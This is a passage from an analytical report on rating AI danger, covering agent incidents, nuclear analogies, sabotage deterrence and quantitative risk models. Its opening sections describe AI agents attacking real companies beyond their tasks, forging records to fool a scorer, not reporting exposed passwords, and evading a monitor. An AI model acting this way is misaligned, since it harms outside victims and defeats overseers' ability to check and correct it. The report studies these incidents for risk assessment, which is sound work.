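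Misconduct spread along with the methods. Once an agent had shown that the attack could work, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined in, usually soon after finding it. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent did so and then justified continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One that had found exposed passwords reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task.

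Restraint also spread among the agents, though less often. Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. When one asked whether it could email a researcher for some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

This is good evidence that a group can do more harm than its members would separately, but it isn't an experiment. The agents that found the board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90 percent doesn't describe agents in general. Agents can also do harm without a group, since the Claude models attacked real companies while working alone. To measure what the group added, a tester would have to give identical agents the same impossible tasks, let only half of them communicate, and compare how many in each half attacked something. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records.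 It made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the two models under investigation.

### Why propensity now counts

A criminal who uses an AI system supplies the harmful aim, so the system's own tendencies matter mainly if they make it refuse. But if nobody supplies one, the danger depends on how likely the system is to do harm unasked, so two equally skilled models can pose very different levels of danger.

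In the AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent). The comparison is rough because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the true difference could be smaller.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how training can create such a tendency. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating could earn rewards. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its enclosure and attacked systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. Before this training, it did not misbehave as much. An assessor who measured only hacking skill could easily have missed the change. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks of this kind, which it had tried to remove from its ordinary training, contributed to its own incidents.

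A model's circumstances affect its behavior as much as its training does. The July test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems it had no legitimate reason to access. A single figure for a model's propensity to attack means little unless the tester says what task the model had, what it had been told and whether its safeguards were on.

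Even a rare tendency matters when a model runs often enough. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A tester who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 43 such runs. The rate for ordinary office work is probably far lower, since these were hacking exercises with safeguards off, but companies run agents far more often than testers do.

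Measuring the tendency directly is difficult because a safe test has to be a simulation. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An assessor needs to know whether they would have held back on the real internet, and the test can't settle that. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle it either. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the original incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real.

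### What restrains people but not agents

Large crimes need accomplices, who may lack the skill, refuse to help or go to the police. If 700 people joined an attack and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. None of OpenAI's 700 agents reported anything. All of them were also skilled and needed no pay.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but copies of one model don't. If one copy sees no reason to call for help, the others probably won't either. This could help a defender if a developer trained its model to report such things, because every group would then include an informer, but an assessor shouldn't count on that at present.

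Copies also work simultaneously and don't sleep. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute around the clock. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of a server to controlling several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the break-in until July 20, although in late May an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board.

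A developer can stop every copy of its agents, a power the police lack over a gang. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights within days of recognising what had happened. This works only if the developer notices in time and holds the only copies of the weights.

The threat of punishment restrains people because they have money, freedom or a career to lose. An agent has none of these, and the threat of ending its run won't deter it if the run is about to end anyway. The agents at OpenAI recruited volunteers for their riskiest experiments from among agents whose runs were almost over.

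They did respond to one penalty, but by hiding their cheating rather than stopping it. They expected the scorer to disqualify cheats, so they put great effort into falsifying the records it would read. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small successful forgeries. A developer that penalises bad behaviour in training similarly risks teaching models to hide it, and Anthropic says it adapted its new training monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

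The law can still deter the people who run agents by holding them liable for the harm their agents do, as it does with owners of dangerous dogs. The threat of liability may persuade a company to seal its test networks properly, but it won't help against an agent whose owner nobody can find. A state may also fear retaliation less if it can blame an attack on a runaway agent.

### Whether "hostile" is the right word

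The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not hostile to the company. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name recalls the folk-tale spirit that grants a wish literally and leaves the wisher worse off. Bostrom uses "genie" differently, to mean a system that waits for its next command. A commentator quoted in Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* finds it unsurprising that a system left to choose its own methods would meet its goal in ways nobody intended.

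That explains the motive but makes the agent sound too innocent, given that it invented people to deceive a volunteer programmer. The victim can hardly tell whether an attacker is malicious, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it learned who was responsible. People lock their doors against burglars, who usually bear them no ill will, and an AI agent that acts without malice calls for precautions too.

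The word "hostile" suggests wrong predictions about AI agents. Someone who wants to hurt a hospital will look for another way in when the first one closes, and won't give up because he is offered an easier task. The agents of 2026 mostly misbehaved on tasks they couldn't complete, and some held back once they understood that a target was real or off limits. Solvable tasks and clearly stated limits should therefore reduce the danger from such agents, though they wouldn't deter a terrorist.

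Anthropic's word "reckless" fits most of the evidence better than "hostile". A reckless driver doesn't want to hit anyone, but he knows the risk and keeps speeding, and the law punishes him without proof of malice. Similarly, many of the agents recognised that an attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway.

The word "hostile" would suit a system that worked against people for its own reasons. Anthropic has published case studies of models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. It found no such aim in its July incidents, where each model kept to its assigned exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents are harder to classify because they stopped working on their exercises and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "collective". Nobody had assigned them that aim, and it had no obvious stopping point.

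## What the comparison with nuclear weapons shows and where it fails

AI systems can have tendencies of their own, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to pass a test. A nuclear warhead has none, so its danger depends almost entirely on what it can destroy and who can set it off. That makes it a tempting model for judging AI. Politicians, executives and researchers often compare the two, but they don't all mean the same thing by the comparison.

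### What people use the comparison to argue

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to American plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." His point was that powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, and that governments can stop it from getting there by withholding chips.

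In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were making a claim about how bad the harm could be. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which assumes that inspectors would have something to inspect. The US Department of Energy has used the comparison to urge speed instead of restraint. "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN," it wrote in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

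People use the comparison to make at least four claims: that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, that the danger comes from the wrong party having it, that governments can stop its spread by controlling an ingredient that is hard to make, and that rivals can deter one another from using it or even building it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, an engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but controlling uranium would not stop anyone from making the virus.

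### What an assessor can count

An assessor of a country's nuclear forces can count or measure most of what matters. Each quantity has a rough AI equivalent, but none of the matches is close:

| Nuclear quantity | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, the energy a bomb releases | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | A score doesn't convert into damage, which also depends on the user and the target |
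| Number of warheads | Number of copies running at once | Anyone with the weights and enough chips can start more |
| Missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver warheads | Internet access, software tools and people who follow the system's advice | Ordinary users already have these |
| Stock of fissile material | Stock of advanced AI chips | Chips are reusable, and most do peaceful work |
| Custody, or who holds the weapons and can authorise their use | Who holds the weights and who has an account | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |

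Experts can misjudge even the yield of a nuclear weapon. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but both did. Because yield has a unit, they could calculate that the explosion was two and a half times as large as predicted. The danger of an AI model has no such unit, so nobody can say that one model is two and a half times as dangerous as another.

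Nuclear inspectors can also check a claim by measuring an object. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A banned missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI has no equivalent, because methods for reading a model's internal workings aren't yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between experts. An inspector checking whether a model would help make a weapon would have to test its behaviour, and the model might recognise the test.

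Custody differs even more. Although the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, only nine states have nuclear weapons by Bostrom's count, and nobody believes a terrorist group has ever had one. The next inventory would reveal a stolen warhead, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the developer would still have the originals.

### Whether the harm could be as large

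The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons can do to a city. No known AI incident has killed people on that scale. The argument that AI could do so depends on threat models, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen, or a system far more capable than today's escaping human control.

Some of these outcomes would be worse than the destruction of a city, but nobody can calculate how likely they are. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Scientists calculated that the risk was below that, and the test went ahead. They could calculate it because they already understood most of the relevant physics. No comparable theory predicts what a more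 capable AI model will do, so a developer who adopted Compton's limit could not show that a model met it.

The comparison can also mislead people about how the harm would happen. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack. It suggests nuclear winter as a better parallel and warns that the usual comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. An assessor who expects a single catastrophe could overlook a series of smaller harms, such as a thousand hospitals losing their files one at a time.

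The comparison therefore adds no evidence about severity. An assessor can base the rating on a threat model that ends in a million deaths and evidence that the system makes the steps in that model more likely. Without both, someone who calls the system "nuclear" is only expressing how worried they are.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom instead asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom then supposes that a bomb needed no enriched uranium or plutonium, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

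Szilard sees that he must keep this secret, but other physicists will soon have the same idea. Few will stop publishing if he doesn't say why, and explaining would spread the secret. He turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in real life, and they warn President Roosevelt. Suppose the government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled students try to guess what the danger is. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell a friend. Spies and careless employees also leak it, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

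The government could try to ban the ingredients instead. Civilisation can't run without metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries. Before they finished, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors would abandon the remaining cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with the materials would be executed on the spot. In his pessimistic version, factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build another bomb, but the knowledge of how to make one would survive until civilisation recovered.

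Bostrom generalises from the story. He compares inventing to pulling balls from an urn without being able to put any back. One of the balls may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless certain present conditions change. Police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and states can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

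The danger in the story depends on the weapon's destructive power, how easy it is to build and people's motive to use it, and more of one can make up for less of another. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. If each homemade bomb killed a million people, devastation would take 1,200 attacks. If 100 million people could build a bomb, about one in 83,000 of them would have to carry out an attack. If building a small bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, a single success would cause devastation.

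### Which of its assumptions AI meets

The assumption about motive concerns people rather than technology, so it clearly holds for AI. Bostrom notes that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The reckless agents of 2026 add the possibility, which he leaves out of this story, that a system might cause a disaster that no person wanted.

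Anyone can download a capable open-weight AI model, but Bostrom's criterion is how easy it is to cause mass destruction, and the evidence doesn't show that any current system makes that easy. In Active Site's trial, novices with AI finished the laboratory work no more often than those without it. AI has made smaller crimes much easier, such as the lone activist's attacks on European political parties. But even thousands of such attacks would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold unless their effects spread, as they might if a computer worm shut down power and water in many countries.

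Destructive power is the hardest assumption to judge, because an AI model is more like Szilard than like the glass and battery, which are themselves the weapon. The danger is that the model will discover or explain an easy method of mass destruction. Szilard could decide whom to tell, but if an open-weight model had learned such a method, anyone who removed its safeguards could get the method from it.

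The thought experiment also leaves defenders with almost nothing to do. Bostrom suspects there may be no technology that protects against nuclear explosions, and owning a bomb doesn't protect a city that can't tell whom to retaliate against. But an AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's network does help protect the hospital, provided someone repairs them in time. "Easy nukes" is therefore a poor model for most cyberattacks. It would better fit an AI-designed pathogen that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Nobody has shown that a current system can provide such a pathogen, so an assessor should use the thought experiment to decide what to test for, not to describe today's AI.

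### Chips as fissile material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium." Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that officials can count and track chips because chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few companies can make. More computing power also produces more capable models. The amount used in training has a correlation of more than 95 percent with a model's overall performance on standard tests.

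Under their plan, sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its buyer. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate on this out of self-interest. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium because neither country wanted terrorists to get it.

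The parallel is good enough to show that controlling chips can slow a country or company that wants to train a leading model or run very many copies. The parallel weakens once someone has trained the model. A terrorist with instructions for a nuclear bomb still needs uranium, but a criminal with a model's weights can run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them, or rent the chips for a few hours. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that releasing dangerous weights is irreversible, and they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

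Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but there is no known minimum amount of computing power for a dangerous model. Klyman and Piliero also list AI's rapidly falling cost among its differences from nuclear weapons. Chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they give off no radiation. Computing power correlates with models' test scores, but this doesn't establish a minimum, because developers also adopted better methods over the same years and some of the improvement may have come from those methods.

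AI chips are also weaker evidence of a dangerous purpose than bomb-grade uranium. Uranium enriched to that level has few peaceful uses, so an undeclared stock is strong evidence of a weapons programme. A building's 10,000 AI chips might be used to train a hacking model, forecast the weather or answer customers' complaints. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help discover a medicine or a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs. Inspectors can still measure how far uranium has been enriched, but they have no similar measurement for AI.

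Amodei's remark about North Korea fails as an analogy for similar reasons. A chip is an ingredient, not a finished weapon, and China already had nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind described Chinese AI as only months behind. A closer parallel would be selling centrifuges to a rival nuclear power that was short of them. Such a sale could still be a serious mistake, and Amodei had a better argument for his position. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was "many years ahead" of China in making chips. If so, withholding them would deprive China of something it couldn't quickly replace.

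He had interests on both sides of the issue. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticising an investor. But he was also asking the government to withhold chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being hit first, because enough of their nuclear weapons would survive the attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start by spying, then secretly interfere with the model's training,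 then launch open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at the data centres only if all this failed. No state would try, because each would expect to be sabotaged.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

The comparison assumes that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that an American system that escaped control would also threaten China. But China might doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. Even a very advanced system would struggle to disable every warhead before China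 could launch one. Delaney estimates the probability that this assumption is true at about 70 percent.

Even if China does expect this, it would also have to be willing and able to sabotage the American project. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and those above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long. But China may hold back because it fears a war or believes it can catch up by copying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it hard to see how far a rival had got, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance of sabotage that delays American development by at least six months.

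The last premise is that the United States would back down instead of fighting or carrying on in protected sites. Most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than win an AI race, but leaders might think that China was bluffing. Delaney again puts the chance at about 60 percent. Multiplying his three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. He describes this as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI by at least six months, but his second premise already includes such a delay. On his numbers, the chance that sabotage causes the delay is therefore 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), and the chance that it does so and the United States then backs down is about 25 percent.

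### Why losing a project deters less than losing a country

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. A formula for nuclear deterrence in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference clear. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

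(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 20 percent, the prize would have to be worth more than 4,050 to justify the strike. For a state racing to build superintelligence, I becomes the cost of its project and π the chance that the project survives sabotage. If sabotage destroys only the project, D is zero, and with the same values of I and π, racing is worthwhile for any prize worth more than 50. A state that valued world domination at 100 would therefore join the race but not launch the nuclear strike.

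Rivals could raise the threshold by threatening something besides the project. If they could do further damage worth 100, the prize would have to exceed 450. But threats of that size, such as missile strikes or attacks on other industries, are also the most likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the same problem would develop as AI projects become better protected against hackers, because deterrence would come to depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

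Critics have also asked what would trigger the sabotage, because AI improves gradually and has no unmistakable event like a nuclear attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) and *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both argue that the proposal lacks conditions that successful deterrence needs, including a clear red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines can be vague and still work. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on America's power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They also propose a fairly specific line, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They say critics take the nuclear parallel too literally. Under MAIM, states would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded, as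 the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliate afterwards.

This answers some of the objections, but it loses much of what made the comparison reassuring. If Cold War deterrence worked, it was because nobody had to attack. Sabotaging a weapons programme is an attack, and it may have to be repeated. Iran, for example, went on enriching uranium for years after Stuxnet. An assessor can reasonably expect sabotage to delay a superintelligence project, but has little reason to assume it will lead to a stable peace.

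AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. Bostrom imagines "safe first strikes", in which new technology makes it easy to track the submarines that guarantee retaliation, so each side is afraid to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same ability, a "transparent ocean", among the weapons that advanced AI might produce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that people can predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. It likens the attempt to "gorillas pondering how they might be defeated by human beings" and argues that whether people would remain in control is a more important question.

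Other strategists take a different lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, so that it has less reason to strike first. This is closer to the logic of the submarines than sabotage is. American policy has not settled on either approach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap, but the strategy it recommends would punish anyone who sabotaged American AI, which would discourage the attacks MAIM depends on.

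Deterrence does not lower the danger from a criminal with a downloaded model. Hendrycks and colleagues intend it for great powers and rely on restricting access to stop terrorists. It doesn't lower the danger from a runaway agent either, because the agent has no country to protect. An assessor should therefore treat deterrence as reducing the danger only when the threat comes from a state whose aims and projects others can observe.

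### What nuclear history can still teach

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons has uses that don't require the two to be closely similar. The paper reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within countries. Hatz is answering an objection that many of the proposals in these works face: AI is too different because it is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and countries don't agree on its risks.

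The comparison with nuclear weapons gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, including how the rivalry over AI differs from the nuclear one. People can also learn from plans that failed. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. One work concludes that rivals are equally unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Another points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, so an AI developer shouldn't count on a long lead in which to finish its safety work. Because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb, people can propose equally bold ideas for AI without seeming absurd.

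These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't help an assessor rate a model. If a comparison is useful both when it fits and when it doesn't, its usefulness can't show how dangerous AI is. Hatz also included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it isn't surprising that they found lessons in it.

The history is disputed. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, which describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. Bostrom adds that scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid a nuclear war. The Cold War therefore doesn't prove that deterrence works, because it is only one case and its explanation is contested.

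Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences outweigh the similarities, and that governments should worry less about who has AI and more about how they behave with it. They suggest borrowing from other agreements, such as a treaty on naval incidents that requires each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar treaty could require notice of AI accidents or large training runs. They also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do. Such rules could restrain governments that care about their reputation, but they would do little to restrain a criminal gang, so it still matters whether such a gang can get access to AI.

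Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch causes harm within the hour, while a release causes harm later, when users choose to misuse the model. A nuclear power can also guard its weapons over decades, while a company that publishes a model's weights gives up control at once.

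### When the comparison may support a danger rating

An assessor may use the comparison in a danger rating after stating which claim it supports, naming the feature of nuclear weapons that makes the claim true of them, and giving separate evidence that the AI system has the same feature. That evidence justifies the rating, and the comparison only helps readers understand it. If the rating would be unjustified without the comparison, the assessor should withdraw the rating.

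Suppose trials showed that an open-weight model helped trained biologists make a virus that could kill millions. An assessor could fairly compare the possible death toll to that of a nuclear attack and say that, as with a bomb, much depends on who has the model. But the trials would give no reason to think that export controls on chips could get the model back, or that the threat of retaliation would stop a cult from using it.

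## Combining capability and control in one estimate

Suppose an assessor finds in testing that a model helps people attack hospitals. The decision to release it still depends on how many people would use it that way, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Since the Cold War, analysts have used formulas to combine such judgements.

### Capability times intent

A common saying among defence analysts is that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote:

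threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the factors multiply, the threat disappears if either falls to zero. Singer wanted to remove capability by having countries hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent.

Singer's formula describes what a government believes about a rival, which may be wrong, but later users dropped the words "perception" and "estimated". The formula also isn't a real calculation, because intent has no unit. If an analyst scores each factor from 1 to 5, a powerful state with almost no wish to attack gets 5 × 1 = 5, the same score as a fanatic with almost no ability to attack (1 × 5). The formula also gives zero threat for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they meant the company no harm.

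### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials had to decide which buildings, ports and power stations to protect. Several of their methods used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss.

The formula works well for floods. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), forecasters may have first used it in the nineteenth century to estimate flood risk on the Thames. The threat is how often the river reaches a certain flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the flood defences fail at that flow, and the consequence is the damage to the houses behind them. Forecasters can estimate all three from records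 and physics, and the threat doesn't change in response to weaknesses in the defences.

A terrorist does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three factors depend on one another because attackers learn and adapt. Suppose a gang will attack one of two hospitals, North or South, and a successful attack costs $10 million. An attack would succeed 40 percent of the time at North and 50 percent at South. The assessor doesn't know which hospital the gang will choose, so he gives each a 50 percent chance. In fact, the gang scans both networks and attacks the weaker one. The region can afford either to repair South thoroughly, which cuts the chance of success there to 5 percent, or to improve both hospitals, which cuts it to 25 percent at each:

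| Defence | Loss predicted by the formula | Expected loss when the gang chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | $4.5 million | $5 million |
| Repair South only | $2.25 million | $4 million |
| Improve both | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The formula favours repairing South, but the gang would then attack North. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one, which in this example leads to improving both North and South.

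The National Research Council similarly accepted the three factors as a sensible way to divide up the problem but found that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. To depend less on guesses about attackers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had already cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes.

What an attacker can find out in advance also matters. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist choosing between attack A, with a 30 percent chance of success, and attack B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare thoroughly for one attack, reducing its toll to 100,000, or partly for both, reducing either toll to 200,000. If the terrorist knows only the odds, he chooses B, and the defender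 should prepare for B. But if he can discover beforehand whether B will work, he switches to A whenever it won't. Preparing partly for both then saves more lives on average, 576,000 compared with 540,000 for preparing only for B.

By Brown and Cox's own numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent when the terrorist can research both plans. They suggest that the danger is lowest in this case, because he sometimes finds that neither plan will work and stays at home. The chance that he attacks does fall from 100 to 72 percent, but every attack now succeeds. An AI system that tells attackers which plans will fail can therefore increase the danger without improving any of the plans.

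### The six-step method

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, adapted the methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom.
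2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends in turn on the separate steps of the attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help, using records of past attacks. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators that can show how much AI has improved, such as scores on hacking tests.
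5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario would change if AI reached a given score. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again.
6. Run a simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Many repetitions produce a range of possible annual losses.

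The result might be a statement such as "we are 90 percent confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

Dividing an attack into steps shows how modest help can add up. If AI raises an attacker's chance at each of five steps from 80 to 90 percent, the chance of completing all five rises from 33 to 59 percent. The method partly answers Cox's objection, because experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. But the other inputs can also depend on one another, as when a higher success rate attracts more gangs. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which is rarely justified.

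### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and including ransomware and the sabotage of power and water systems. It uses two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. It compares the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI able to solve every problem in both sets.

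The AI of 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in email fraud by amateurs, because AI could research victims and write personal messages. The increase didn't consistently rise or fall with attackers' skill. Its main source varied between scenarios, but was never the number of attempts per attacker. Expected damage was significantly higher still with AI that could solve every test problem.

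Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also suspect a flaw in the estimates. Where the baseline allowed for a small chance of enormous losses, the estimates with AI often left that possibility out, which lowered the average.

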